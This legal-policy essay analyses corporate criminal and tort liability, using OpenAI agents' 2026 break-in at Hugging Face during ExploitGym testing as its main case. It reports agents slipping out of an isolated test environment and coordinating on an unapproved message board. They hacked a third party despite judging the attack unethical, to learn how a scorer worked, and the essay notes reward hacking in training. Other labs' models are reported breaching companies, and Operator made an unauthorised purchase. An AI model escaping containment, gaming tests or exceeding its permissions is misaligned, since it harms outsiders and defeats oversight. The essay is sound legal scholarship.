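A company has no mind of its own, so courts usually attribute an employee's state of mind to it. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a railway whose managers had paid illegal rebates on sugar shipments. American federal courts still follow this approach. The employee must have committed the offence within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company, but the company may be guilty even if it had forbidden the conduct.

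The *Model Penal Code* is stricter about whose mind counts. For most serious offences, a company is liable only if its board or a senior manager authorised, committed or recklessly tolerated the crime. English courts traditionally looked for a "directing mind and will" near the top of the company. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), the House of Lords decided that a branch manager was too junior to count.

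Sometimes no single employee knows enough to make the company liable. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a bank had failed to report a customer's cash withdrawals of more than $10,000, each made by presenting several smaller cheques together. The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew. The appeal court approved, because a company could otherwise escape liability by dividing information between departments. Other judges have been wary of such collective knowledge. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), another appeal court refused to let a jury combine what several innocent employees knew to find that the company had knowingly made a false claim.

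Wilful blindness covers people who avoid knowledge on purpose. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a company copied a rival's deep fryer, then had a lawyer check for patents without telling him about the copying. The U.S. Supreme Court treated this as equivalent to knowing about the patent. It held that a defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. It rejected a looser test that required only deliberate indifference to a known risk. The case was civil, but the Court took the doctrine from criminal law.

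To prove that a company was reckless, a prosecutor normally finds a reckless employee and attributes that employee's attitude to the company. Each of these methods starts with something a person thought or knew, even if it was only a suspicion or one piece of the relevant information.

### What OpenAI authorised and what its employees knew

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security weaknesses. OpenAI says in its technical report of August 2026 that it switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and ran the test in an environment it meant to isolate from the internet. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which draws on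 six days at OpenAI's premises, the instructions told each agent to attack its practice target only through one specified weakness. OpenAI had therefore authorised the agents to hack their practice targets, but not Hugging Face.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. They ran their own code there, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. METR estimates that about 700 agents took part, out of roughly 1,200 exchanging messages on a board OpenAI had never approved.

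OpenAI's employees had seen some of the earlier signs:

- Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a message board and moving through the internal network. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- On 5 July, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. They took it offline, tightened its security and reported the flaw to the software's maker.
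- On 7 July, OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests. Agents reached the internet the next day, and later got past its controls through a flaw that nobody had known about.

OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. It concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Agents doing unrelated work had also used other people's Hugging Face credentials in May. If anyone at OpenAI noticed this at the time, it would be much easier to argue that the company foresaw an attack on Hugging Face.

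### What the agents wanted

Early accounts described the break-in as a search for test answers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets and might not have considered this cheating. A Hugging Face employee who studied the attack said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI's August report still describes agents trying to cheat by finding solutions online.

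METR reached a different conclusion after examining about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake. Within hours of setting up the board, they worked out how to produce the answers the test expected, so they had little need for an answer key. But they believed that the scorer would also check how they had found the answers, although, as METR understands it, OpenAI had not set up such a check. The agents hoped to find records of other test runs at Hugging Face that would show how the scorer worked.

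METR also found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, which contradicts the suggestion that they did not realise they were doing anything wrong. They joined in because they thought the research on cheating would be useful and were inclined to help their "peers".

METR's account of the motive is the better supported of the two, because it explains why agents that could already produce the answers kept going. However, there was too much material for people to read, so copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, did much of the analysis. METR warns that these copies often adopted the perspective of the agents they were studying, and may have described those agents too favorably.

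The disagreement matters less in law than it seems to, because a burglar who breaks into a school to learn how the examiners mark and one who breaks in to steal the answers both intend to break in. It matters more to an engineer, because an agent whose goal is to get the answers may stop once it has them, while one whose goal is to disguise how it got them has a reason to interfere with the records that people use to supervise it.

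Other laboratories disclosed similar cases in 2026. Anthropic found that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, two of which had not noticed. According to Mondaq (2026), which published a law firm's note on the incidents, Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration that left some test environments connected to the internet, although it had told the models they had no access. A model that believed this might have taken a real company's computers for part of the exercise, and a human tester who made the same mistake would lack a guilty mind. Meta also attributed a break-in by one of its models to a misconfiguration, and Google made a similar disclosure, as the Associated Press reported in the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?*

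### Why the rules for companies fit badly

The law professor Gabriel Weil, quoted in The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, says OpenAI would have been liable for an employee who broke into Hugging Face. But an AI agent is not an employee or a legal person, so it has no recognised state of mind for a court to attribute to the company. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told the Associated Press that even if an agent acted intentionally, it would be hard to attribute that intent to its developer.

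Even if the agents were treated as employees, the problem would remain. Federal courts require the employee to have meant, at least partly, to benefit the company. An employee who burgled another firm to cheat on his employer's exam would not be acting to benefit his employer, and these agents were likewise trying to fool OpenAI's own test.

A prosecutor can prove more with collective knowledge, which combines what a company's employees each knew. By 5 July, OpenAI's employees between them knew that agents had communicated through an unapproved channel, reached the internet against the rules, and moved through the internal network. They also knew that someone had seized control of a service those agents used. But knowing that agents might escape is different from knowing that they would attack another company. Combining what employees knew also can't create an intention that none of them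 had.

Wilful blindness fits poorly because the responders investigated the alerts in June and July, even if they underestimated what they found. It might fit better if internal messages showed that managers had discouraged them from looking further.

Recklessness fits best. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI restarted the tests with safeguards still reduced, two days after discovering a serious compromise of its own systems. The defence would reply that OpenAI had closed the weaknesses it knew about and the agents then found a new one. The prosecutor would also have to show that someone at OpenAI saw the risk and that ignoring it was much worse than an ordinary lapse. If the offence required a senior manager to have tolerated the risk, the on-call staff's decision in June might not count.

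The published facts support a stronger case for negligence than for recklessness, but almost everything the public knows about what employees knew comes from OpenAI. METR examined the agents' behaviour, but its agreement with OpenAI excluded any review of how effective the safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation were.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

Even clear proof of recklessness might not establish liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. The act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Fraud and related activity in connection with computers*, contains several offences that require different mental states. These are the most relevant to a break-in by AI agents.

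| Offence | What the defendant does | State of mind for that act | State of mind for the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information, (a)(2) | Accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information | Intention | None specified |
| Fraud, (a)(4) | Accesses a protected computer without authorisation to further a fraud | Knowledge, with intent to defraud | None specified beyond the fraud |
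| Damage by transmission, (a)(5)(A) | Causes the transmission of a program, code or command | Knowledge | Intention |
| Reckless damage, (a)(5)(B) | Accesses a protected computer without authorisation | Intention | Recklessness |
| Damage and loss, (a)(5)(C) | Accesses a protected computer without authorisation | Intention | None specified |

The reckless damage offence is the one lawyers mention most often in connection with AI. Most of its elements would be easy for a prosecutor to prove in the Hugging Face case. The act defines "person" to include companies. "Protected computers" include those used in interstate commerce, which covers Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face had not authorised anyone to enter its production systems, and being a customer did not give OpenAI that authorisation.

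"Damage" means impairing the integrity or availability of data, programs, systems or information. Copying files may not qualify, but the agents also altered a private code repository and started programs of their own on the company's systems. A prosecutor would have to persuade a court that this impaired the systems' integrity, and then prove that OpenAI was reckless about the damage.

The remaining element is intentional access without authorisation. OpenAI's employees intended the agents to break into practice targets. No public evidence suggests that any of them intended the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems, so this element is missing unless a court attributes the agents' intention to the company. The recklessness in this provision concerns the damage, and the defendant must still have meant to gain access. The law firm's note on Mondaq quotes the whole provision, including the words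 "intentionally accesses", but its summary says only that the act has a "built-in recklessness standard" and that a company that disables safeguards could face liability. Someone who read only the summary could easily think that reckless testing is the offence.

The note also relies on *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeal court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program spread across university, government and military computers without further direction from him. The case is a poor analogy for a runaway agent because Morris designed his program to enter computers he had no permission to use, and misjudged only how much trouble it would cause. The court held that the law then in force required intention for the access but not for the damage. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), which the note also cites, Porsche allegedly damaged vehicles with a remote software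 update. It had sent the update on purpose, so the access was again intentional.

A civil claim under the same act faces the same difficulty, because victims can sue only over a violation of the act. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a note by the law firm Dickinson Wright, gives a minimum loss of $5,000. The act also expressly rules out claims under it for negligent software design. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said on 31 July that the company was not taking legal action for the time being. Others have sued OpenAI under different laws. A nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology is relying on California's computer crime and unfair competition laws, and Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

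In June 2026, before any of these incidents became public, President Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to access computers illegally. The order does not change what prosecutors have to prove.

### What officials and lawyers mean by "reckless"

Part of the public disagreement about prosecuting developers comes from people using the same words for different mental states. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told AFP in an article carried by The Straits Times that a criminal case would probably fail because the company would have to be "at least reckless", which he explained as being "substantially certain the crime would occur" and going ahead anyway. Under the *Model Penal Code*, that is knowledge, and a developer can be reckless even if it thinks an attack will probably not happen.

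Calo's definition therefore makes recklessness sound harder to prove than it is. His prediction may still be right, because the federal hacking law also requires intentional access. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, uses the word more conventionally. He told the Associated Press that the Justice Department had statutes it could use against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents". He thought the department would also have to decide whether to make an example of the company.

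FBI director Kash Patel set a much higher bar when he told Congress that he wanted to pursue people who created models "for the specific purpose and with the intention to commit a criminal act". The Code calls this purpose. Patel was describing how the bureau should use its resources, so his remarks don't show that he thinks the law is equally narrow. He added that the authorities should not punish someone who lawfully creates a model that a criminal then alters. That concern is reasonable, but no criminal had altered OpenAI's agents.

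Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, doubts that courts are ready to find the necessary state of mind in anything nonhuman. He described a choice between strict liability for a company whose agent breaks out and a negligence test of whether anyone could have foreseen the breakout. Both address civil claims. Calo expects foreseeability to be easier to prove in future cases, now that such a break-in has happened.

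### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill that would close part of the gap. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that it would make both the operators and the developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. The bill was not yet law on 9 November, when Dickinson Wright described what would follow if it passed.

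MeriTalk describes two main rules. The first would apply parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to an operator that knowingly runs an AI agent "that recklessly causes" hacking damage or loss. The second would make a developer liable if it knew or had reason to know of an agent's hacking capabilities and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could also ask courts to stop operators and developers from committing hacking offences.

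The first rule leaves open whose recklessness counts. On a literal reading of MeriTalk's summary, the agent has to be reckless, while the operator only has to know that it is running the agent. A court would then need a way to find recklessness in a machine, and an operator could be guilty without having ignored any risk itself. But Hawley's own account, quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, points to human recklessness. He wrote that companies would be liable "when they design the agents in a reckless fashion", and users when they deploy agents recklessly. Under Hawley's version, courts would not have to look for a machine's state of mind, and the rule would be easier to reconcile with ordinary criminal law. If the bill's wording instead requires the agent to be reckless, the senators should change it.

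The second rule would matter more in a case like the one at Hugging Face. OpenAI ran ExploitGym to measure its models' hacking capabilities, so it could hardly deny having reason to know of them. The dispute would be over whether OpenAI's safeguards were reasonable, and the warnings in May, June and July would all be relevant. The prosecution would not need to prove that anyone foresaw the attack or intended the access. The bill's definitions would determine whether the rule covers a developer that only tests a model internally.

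*Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) describes Hawley as pushing for strict developer liability at a Senate hearing the day before the announcement. The rule that MeriTalk describes is closer to negligence, because "had reason to know" covers a developer that never thought about the matter. It is not strict liability, because a developer with reasonable safeguards would have a defence. Negligence is a common basis for awarding damages but an unusually weak one for sending someone to prison, which Murphy says the heads of AI companies could face.

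### Strict criminal liability for developers

Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, would go further than the senators and create strict liability offences for developers, covering public harm and systemic risks. In one of his scenarios, a user gives an agent a lawful goal and the agent commits a crime in pursuing it. The agent might do this by using an online job platform to hire people who do not know what they are helping with. As in Abbott and Sarch's Hard AI Crimes, no human is criminally at fault. Krook calls this a responsibility gap, a term the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004 for harms caused by machines whose behaviour their makers cannot predict.

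Krook would also hold users and hired workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and keep offences based on intent for people who knowingly bypass an AI system's safeguards. He considers punishing the agent itself impractical.

The gap behind his argument for strict liability exists because developers cannot predict what their agents will do, and that may also make it unfair to convict them. On Hart's principle, a developer should have had a fair opportunity to obey the law. If developers can obey only by releasing no agents at all, legislators would do better to ban the dangerous ones or require a licence, so that developers know in advance what is forbidden.

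Another difficulty is deciding whom to convict. When an agent commits a crime, the developer, the firm that deployed the agent or the user may have made a mistake, or nobody may have. Strict liability lets a prosecutor avoid establishing who was at fault, but the person convicted may then be whoever was easiest to find. *Panel* (Keith, 2026) reports a discussion in which participants warned against assigning criminal intent to a developer merely because its agent broke the law. Under a strict liability offence, the court does not have to invent an intention, but the developer is still convicted.

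Strict criminal liability could also discourage developers from admitting what their agents have done. OpenAI published a detailed report and gave METR more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. METR says it was aware, while negotiating what to publish, that its report might deter other developers from inviting outsiders in. If a break-in by an agent were a crime no matter how careful the developer had been, each transcript could help convict the developer. The public might then learn less about these incidents, particularly because victims don't always notice them.

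Canada's version of strict liability addresses some of these objections by allowing a defence of due diligence. Under that rule, OpenAI would have to explain why it let the June run continue and why it restarted the tests on 7 July. If the offence carried fines for the company and no prison sentences, it would require little more than the senators' second rule does, except that it would shift the burden of proof.

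### Whether a knowledge standard rewards not looking

The law firm's note on Mondaq advises companies to document every decision to reduce safeguards, including the risk assessment and the names of the people who approved it. It says such a record can be an effective defence against a charge of recklessness. The same record would also prove that the company knew about the risk, so an executive might conclude that it is safer not to assess the risk.

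An example with invented figures shows the incentive. A developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new agent will break into other companies' computers. A test that would settle the question costs $1 million, and retraining the agent to remove the problem costs $10 million. The penalty for a break-in is $100 million.

If the developer is liable only for dangers it knew about, skipping the test costs nothing, while testing has an expected cost of $3 million: $1 million for the test plus a 20% chance of having to spend $10 million. If the developer is also liable for dangers it had reason to know about, skipping the test carries an expected penalty of $20 million, so testing is much cheaper.

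Wilful blindness requires a developer to believe that a fact is highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A developer that sees a 20% risk and skips a test to save money does neither. A recklessness standard would cover a developer that estimates the risk at 20% and releases the agent anyway, because it has consciously disregarded that risk. But a developer that never estimates the risk may not count as reckless either.

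The example leaves out the other reasons developers have to look. An agent that attacks outsiders may also attack its developer, as OpenAI's did. Anthropic found its three break-ins by searching its own test transcripts, even though each discovery could expose it to lawsuits. However, it searched only after OpenAI's disclosure.

A developer can fail to know a great deal about its own models. After the break-in, OpenAI reviewed millions of records of its models' training and testing, including their written reasoning. It found that cheating had increased during the training that produced the main model involved, and that this training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting weaknesses in their surroundings. OpenAI could have found at least some of this earlier. Under a knowledge standard, unread information in a company's files does not count against it, but under the senators' "reason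 to know" test it might.

Legislators could reserve prison for people who knew of a danger or consciously ignored it, and fine companies that fail to test their agents or read the results. The fine should not depend on whether an agent has hurt anyone, because a developer that never tests its agents may, by luck, go years without one causing harm. Prosecutors would also need to be more lenient with a developer that finds and promptly corrects dangerous behavior than with one that never tested for it. Otherwise testing would still produce the best evidence against the companies that did it.

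## Choosing between negligence and strict liability for a developer

If a developer's agent destroys a client's tax records, fining the developer doesn't compensate the client. Legislators and judges have to decide whether the developer should pay damages only when it was negligent, or whenever its agent does harm. Their choice affects both who bears the loss and the developer's incentives to test an agent, restrict it or keep it off the market.

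### The Hand formula and Shavell's model

To find negligence, a court has to decide how much care was reasonable. The best-known formula comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge called the *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor after a tug's crew adjusted its lines. It struck a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours, and anyone on board could have reported the leak in time for nearby tugs to pump it out. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the burden of a precaution (B), the probability of an accident without it (P) and the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution was negligent if

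B < P × L.

Few precautions remove a risk completely, so economists usually compare the burden of a precaution with the reduction in expected harm (the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss). Suppose, using invented figures in millions of dollars, that a developer could release an agent for four kinds of work, worth 12, 9, 6 and 4 to it before costs. Each release has a 1% chance of causing an accident that costs 1,000, so its expected harm is 10. Extra testing costs 3 per release and cuts the chance to 0.4%, which lowers the expected harm to 4. Because testing costs 3 and reduces expected harm by 6, a developer that skips it is negligent.

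*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) showed that both rules give such a developer a reason to take care, but only strict liability also gives it a reason to limit a risky activity. Under negligence, the developer tests because testing costs 3, which is less than the 10 it would otherwise expect to pay in damages. It then owes nothing, even though each release still causes an expected harm of 4. Under strict liability, it still tests but also pays for the remaining harm, so each release costs it 7.

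| Release | Worth | Developer's gain under negligence | Developer's gain under strict liability | Net value to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 9 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| D | 4 | 1 | −3 | −3 |

Under negligence, the developer makes all four releases, with a total net value to society of 3. Under strict liability, it makes only A and B, for a total of 7. With no liability, it would skip the testing and release everything, for a total of −9.

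A court could in principle call release C negligent because its benefits didn't justify its risks. But courts usually ask how carefully someone drove and rarely whether the trip was worth making, and Shavell's model assumes that they never consider the second question. He shows that a court can partly compensate by demanding more care than would otherwise be sensible, which makes the activity less attractive. AI may be an easier case than driving, since releasing a model is a single decision that leaves a written record. If judges were willing to decide whether a developer should have released a model at all, negligence would deter some of the unjustified releases that Shavell relies on strict liability to deter.

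Negligence also gives a developer no reason to take precautions that courts don't know about. Suppose its researchers think of another check, which costs 1 and cuts the remaining expected harm from 4 to 2. If no outsider has heard of the check, no court will blame the developer for leaving it out. The developer would therefore spend 1 and save nothing under negligence, but under strict liability it would spend 1 and save 2 in expected damages. This matters more for AI than for barges, because many of the most useful safety methods may not exist yet.

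The difference between the rules shrinks when the only people at risk are customers who understand the danger. A customer who expects to bear a harm of 4 will pay 4 less for the agent. Releases C and D would then bring in only 2 and 0, less than the cost of testing, so the developer would drop them even under negligence. But if customers believe the expected harm is only 1, they will pay 5 for C and the developer will release it. The accounting firm could perhaps have roughly judged the risk to its files, but its client may not have known that the firm used an agent. Strict liability is most useful for protecting people like this client, and strangers such as Hugging Face, because they aren't buying the agent and so can't negotiate a lower price for the risk.

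### When the developer cannot pay

All these results assume that the developer can pay for the harm. Suppose its assets are only 400, while an accident still costs 1,000.

| Rule | Expected cost with testing | Expected cost without testing | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 3 + (0.4% × 400) = 4.6 | 1% × 400 = 4.0 | Skip the testing |
| Negligence | 3 | 1% × 400 = 4.0 | Test |

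Under strict liability, testing now costs 3 and saves the developer only 2.4 in expected damages, because it can't lose more than 400 in any accident. Under negligence, testing removes the whole expected payment of 4. With assets of A, the developer tests under strict liability if

3 + 0.004A < 0.01A,

which means assets above 500. Under negligence it tests if 3 < 0.01A, so assets above 300 are enough. Below 300, neither rule works.

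Limited assets also weaken strict liability's effect on the number of releases. Under strict liability, a developer with assets of 400 expects to pay 4 per untested release, so it makes A, B and C and breaks even on D. If it skips D, the total value to society is −3, compared with 3 under negligence. Strict liability therefore does worse than negligence for this developer, although it did better for a wealthy one.

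Lawyers call a defendant "judgment-proof" if it can't pay the full damages. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) describes an extreme case. In 1973 Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company owned by two former Allied employees. The plant discharged Kepone into the James River. The Environmental Protection Agency fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but by then the company was worth $32. An AI developer could similarly license a model to a small firm that runs the riskiest agents, which is a reason not to make deployers alone liable.

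The advantage of a negligence rule in this example depends on courts recognising when the developer has been negligent. If the developer skips the testing and an accident follows, the victim has to prove that the testing was reasonable and that the developer left it out. If the developer has assets of 400 and victims win only half of these cases, it expects to pay 2 for skipping a test that costs 3, so it skips the test. The rule leads it to test only if victims win more than three-quarters of the cases, which would be hard when the developer holds the test records.

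### The test for abnormally dangerous activities

Judges already impose strict liability for some activities, and have been arguing about which ones since *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). A mill owner hired contractors to build a reservoir, and the water burst through disused shafts into a neighbour's coal mine. Although the mill owner had not been careless himself, the English courts held him liable, on the principle that someone who brings onto his land a thing likely to cause harm if it escapes is liable for the harm if it does. In the House of Lords, Lord Cairns confined the rule to "non-natural" uses of land.

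American judges often rely on the *Restatements of Torts*, in which the American Law Institute summarises case law. The *Second Restatement* (1977) lists six factors for deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous. The table applies them to developing frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time.

| Factor | Frontier AI development |
|---|---|
| A high degree of risk of some harm | Met for minor losses; disputed for severe ones |
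| A likelihood that the harm will be great | Depends on the model's abilities and what it can reach |
| Reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk | Probably met, since nobody can yet verify that a model is aligned |
| The activity is not a matter of common usage | Few companies train such models, but very many people use them |
| The activity is inappropriate to the place | Fits software badly; the nearest equivalent is the computer system the agent can access |
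| The danger outweighs the value to the community | Hard to show, because the value is large |

The first three factors can conflict. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes how OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without his permission, despite safeguards against unapproved purchases. This suggests that care doesn't eliminate the risk, but the harm was trivial compared with that from a burst reservoir. A model that can break into computer networks is a much better candidate for strict liability because it could do far more damage.

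The *Third Restatement* (2010) reduces the test to two requirements. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone uses reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. The test no longer includes the activity's value, which helps someone suing an AI developer. But the physical harm requirement may exclude lost tax records and stolen data.

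Judge Richard Posner explained the purpose of the factors in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990). American Cyanamid had loaded acrylonitrile, a flammable and toxic chemical, into a railway tank car, which leaked in a yard near Chicago. The railway company that ran the yard had to pay nearly $1 million for the clean-up, and argued that American Cyanamid should be strictly liable because shipping the chemical was abnormally dangerous. Posner explained that strict liability is for accidents that care cannot prevent, but that people can avoid by moving the activity, changing it or doing less of it. His example was a balloonist who landed in a New York vegetable garden in 1822. The balloonist could not control where he landed, however skilled he was, so the way to protect the garden was to fly somewhere else. Posner decided that negligence was enough for the tank car, because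 the leak was caused by carelessness and sending such cars around every city was impractical.

Posner also stressed that activities, not substances, are abnormally dangerous. On that reasoning, a court should classify particular uses of AI rather than AI itself. Using a model to sort invoices on an isolated computer may call for only an ordinary negligence standard, while testing the same model's hacking abilities with its safeguards off is closer to flying a balloon over a city. The developer running that test may be unable to make the model safe, but can choose where to run it and whether the test is worth the risk.

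### Weil's case for strict liability, insurance and punitive damages

Gabriel Weil wants to treat all frontier AI development as abnormally dangerous, and his *Your AI Breaks It?* compares it with blasting and keeping a pet tiger. His main argument is that negligence is hard to prove. *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?* points out that someone who alleges negligence must first establish what counts as reasonable care in training and containing a frontier model. Developers don't know how to verify that a model is aligned, and they hold most of the evidence. Under strict liability, the victim would not have to prove a lack of reasonable care.

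Weil wrote this in July 2026 and used the Hugging Face break-in as his example of a danger that remains despite reasonable precautions. OpenAI's later account of the warnings it had received makes the incident look more like the leak from Posner's tank car, which better care might have prevented. Weil's argument about proof still holds, because victims can't count on a developer publishing its mistakes. But strict liability doesn't remove every problem of proof, since under any rule a victim has to know whom to sue. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events without identifying the model that had attacked it.

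Strict liability alone would not solve the problem of limited assets, so Weil adds compulsory insurance. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), the announcement of a talk he gave, describes insurance requirements that increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. Weil would apply them when a developer starts using a model internally, or earlier, because the Hugging Face agents were never on sale.

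Suppose the developer with assets of 400 has to insure against the full loss of 1,000. If the insurer can check whether the developer has tested, it will charge about 4 for a tested release and 10 for an untested one. Testing then saves 6 in premiums and costs 3, so the developer tests, and each release costs it 7 in all. It makes only releases A and B, and society gains 7, just as if the developer were rich. If the insurer can't observe the testing, it has to charge the same premium either way, and the developer has no reason to test. Compulsory insurance would therefore work only as well as insurers can judge the safety of AI systems.

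Some losses are too large for any insurer to cover, or would fall on too many policyholders at once, as could happen if thousands of copies of one model failed in the same way. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, thinks most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes after which compensation would not be feasible. He proposes that courts add punitive damages in smaller cases, so that developers pay in advance for the catastrophes they risked.

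Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of causing an accident that costs 50, and a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs 100,000. The expected harm is 1 from the accident and 10 from the catastrophe, but the developer will never pay for the catastrophe. The punitive damages after an accident should be

(0.01% × 100,000) / 2% = 500.

Before releasing the agent, the developer then expects to pay 2% × (50 + 500) = 11, the full expected harm.

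The court would have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened, and an estimate ten times too high would make the punitive damages ten times too high. The proposal also conflicts with current American law. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless defendants, whereas Weil's proposal would impose them for creating a risk, regardless of anyone's state of mind. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court said that few punitive awards would be constitutional if they exceeded nine times the compensation. The award in this example is ten times the compensation, and a realistic catastrophe could require a ratio in the thousands.

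A developer might also respond by preventing only the small accidents. If it cut their probability from 2% to 0.2% and courts kept awarding 550, its expected payment would fall from 11 to 1.1, but the catastrophe would be as likely as before. Weil concedes that developers could have strong incentives to eliminate small accidents without doing much about the larger danger. He would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. The limit is sensible, but courts would need to know a good deal about AI safety to apply it. For example, they might have to judge whether teaching an agent to ask before deleting files also makes it less likely to do something far worse.

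Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think tort law should mainly fill gaps until legislators set up proper regulation. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) replies that liability directly addresses the central problem, that developers don't bear the risks they create for others. Weil's argument is stronger for losses that a developer and its insurer could pay, because the developer usually knows more than a regulator about which precautions would work. For a catastrophe, his proposal depends on a smaller accident happening first and the victim suing, whereas a regulator can stop a dangerous release without waiting for either.

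### Objections to making developers pay for everything

*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his main article, attributes most objections to people who doubt that AI could be catastrophic or that his proposals could become law. Other objections don't depend on either doubt.

One is that developers fail to capture many of the benefits of their work, so if they have to pay for all the harm, they will release too little. Suppose each of the four releases also brings outsiders a benefit worth 3, for which nobody pays the developer. The net values to society become 8, 5, 2 and 0. Negligence, which lets all four go ahead, produces a total of 15, while strict liability produces 13. In this example, negligence does better whenever the outside benefit is more than 2 per release.

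This objection is sound in theory, but it applies to almost every useful industry, including ones that already pay for the harm they cause. Governments can also reward benefits to outsiders directly, through research grants, prizes or tax relief. Excusing a developer from damages is a poorly targeted subsidy because its size depends on the expected harm. In the example, it is worth 4 per release because the remaining expected harm is 4. If that harm were 8, the subsidy would double even though outsiders would benefit no more than before.

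A more strictly legal objection is that AI is already in common usage. Weil can answer that training a frontier model is rare, even if using one is not. But the commentary to the *Third Restatement* treats supplying gas and electricity as common, even though few companies do it, because their pipes and wires reach almost everyone. A judge could easily apply the same reasoning to AI models.

The better response is to question the requirement that the activity be uncommon. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that courts are right to ask whether an activity remains very dangerous despite reasonable care, but wrong to ask whether it is uncommon. If AI developers were strictly liable only while their products were rare, strict liability would end as the products spread and the total harm grew. The legal scholar George Fletcher defended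 the requirement in 1972, arguing that people who impose similar risks on one another, as drivers do, have no complaint if each bears his own losses. Even if he was right about drivers, an accounting firm's client poses nothing like the risk to an AI developer that the developer's agent poses to the client.

The objection about misuse has more force. If a criminal uses a model to write malicious software, it seems unfair to charge the developer for the whole loss. English judges limited *Rylands* similarly in *Rickards v Lothian* (1913), where a building's owner did not have to pay after a stranger deliberately blocked a washbasin and flooded the floor below. On the other hand, the criminal may be anonymous or penniless, and the developer's safeguards affect how easy the crime is. But negligence deals with misuse fairly well, because outsiders can send a model harmful requests and see how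 it responds. A court can therefore compare developers' safeguards much more easily than it can judge whether a model has hidden aims. The bills in Rhode Island and New York that Weil supports hold the developer strictly liable only if no user or intermediary was negligent or intended the harmful conduct.

The last objection is that strict liability can drive safer products off the market. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) examines small private aircraft in the United States, where manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986. According to the study, this reduced sales of new aircraft by 90%, so owners kept flying old ones. Nelson and Drews estimate that the ageing of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led more people to buy homebuilt planes, which crash more often.

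An AI developer's customers could likewise turn to an older model, or to a free one whose maker has no assets to lose. The aircraft makers, though, were exposed to lawsuits for an unusually long time. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) notes that people could sue over planes built decades earlier, which the manufacturers could no longer alter or withdraw. A developer can switch off an old model that runs on its own servers but can't recall one that the public has downloaded, so the comparison with aircraft is closest for developers who release their models for download.

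### How companies and victims responded in other industries

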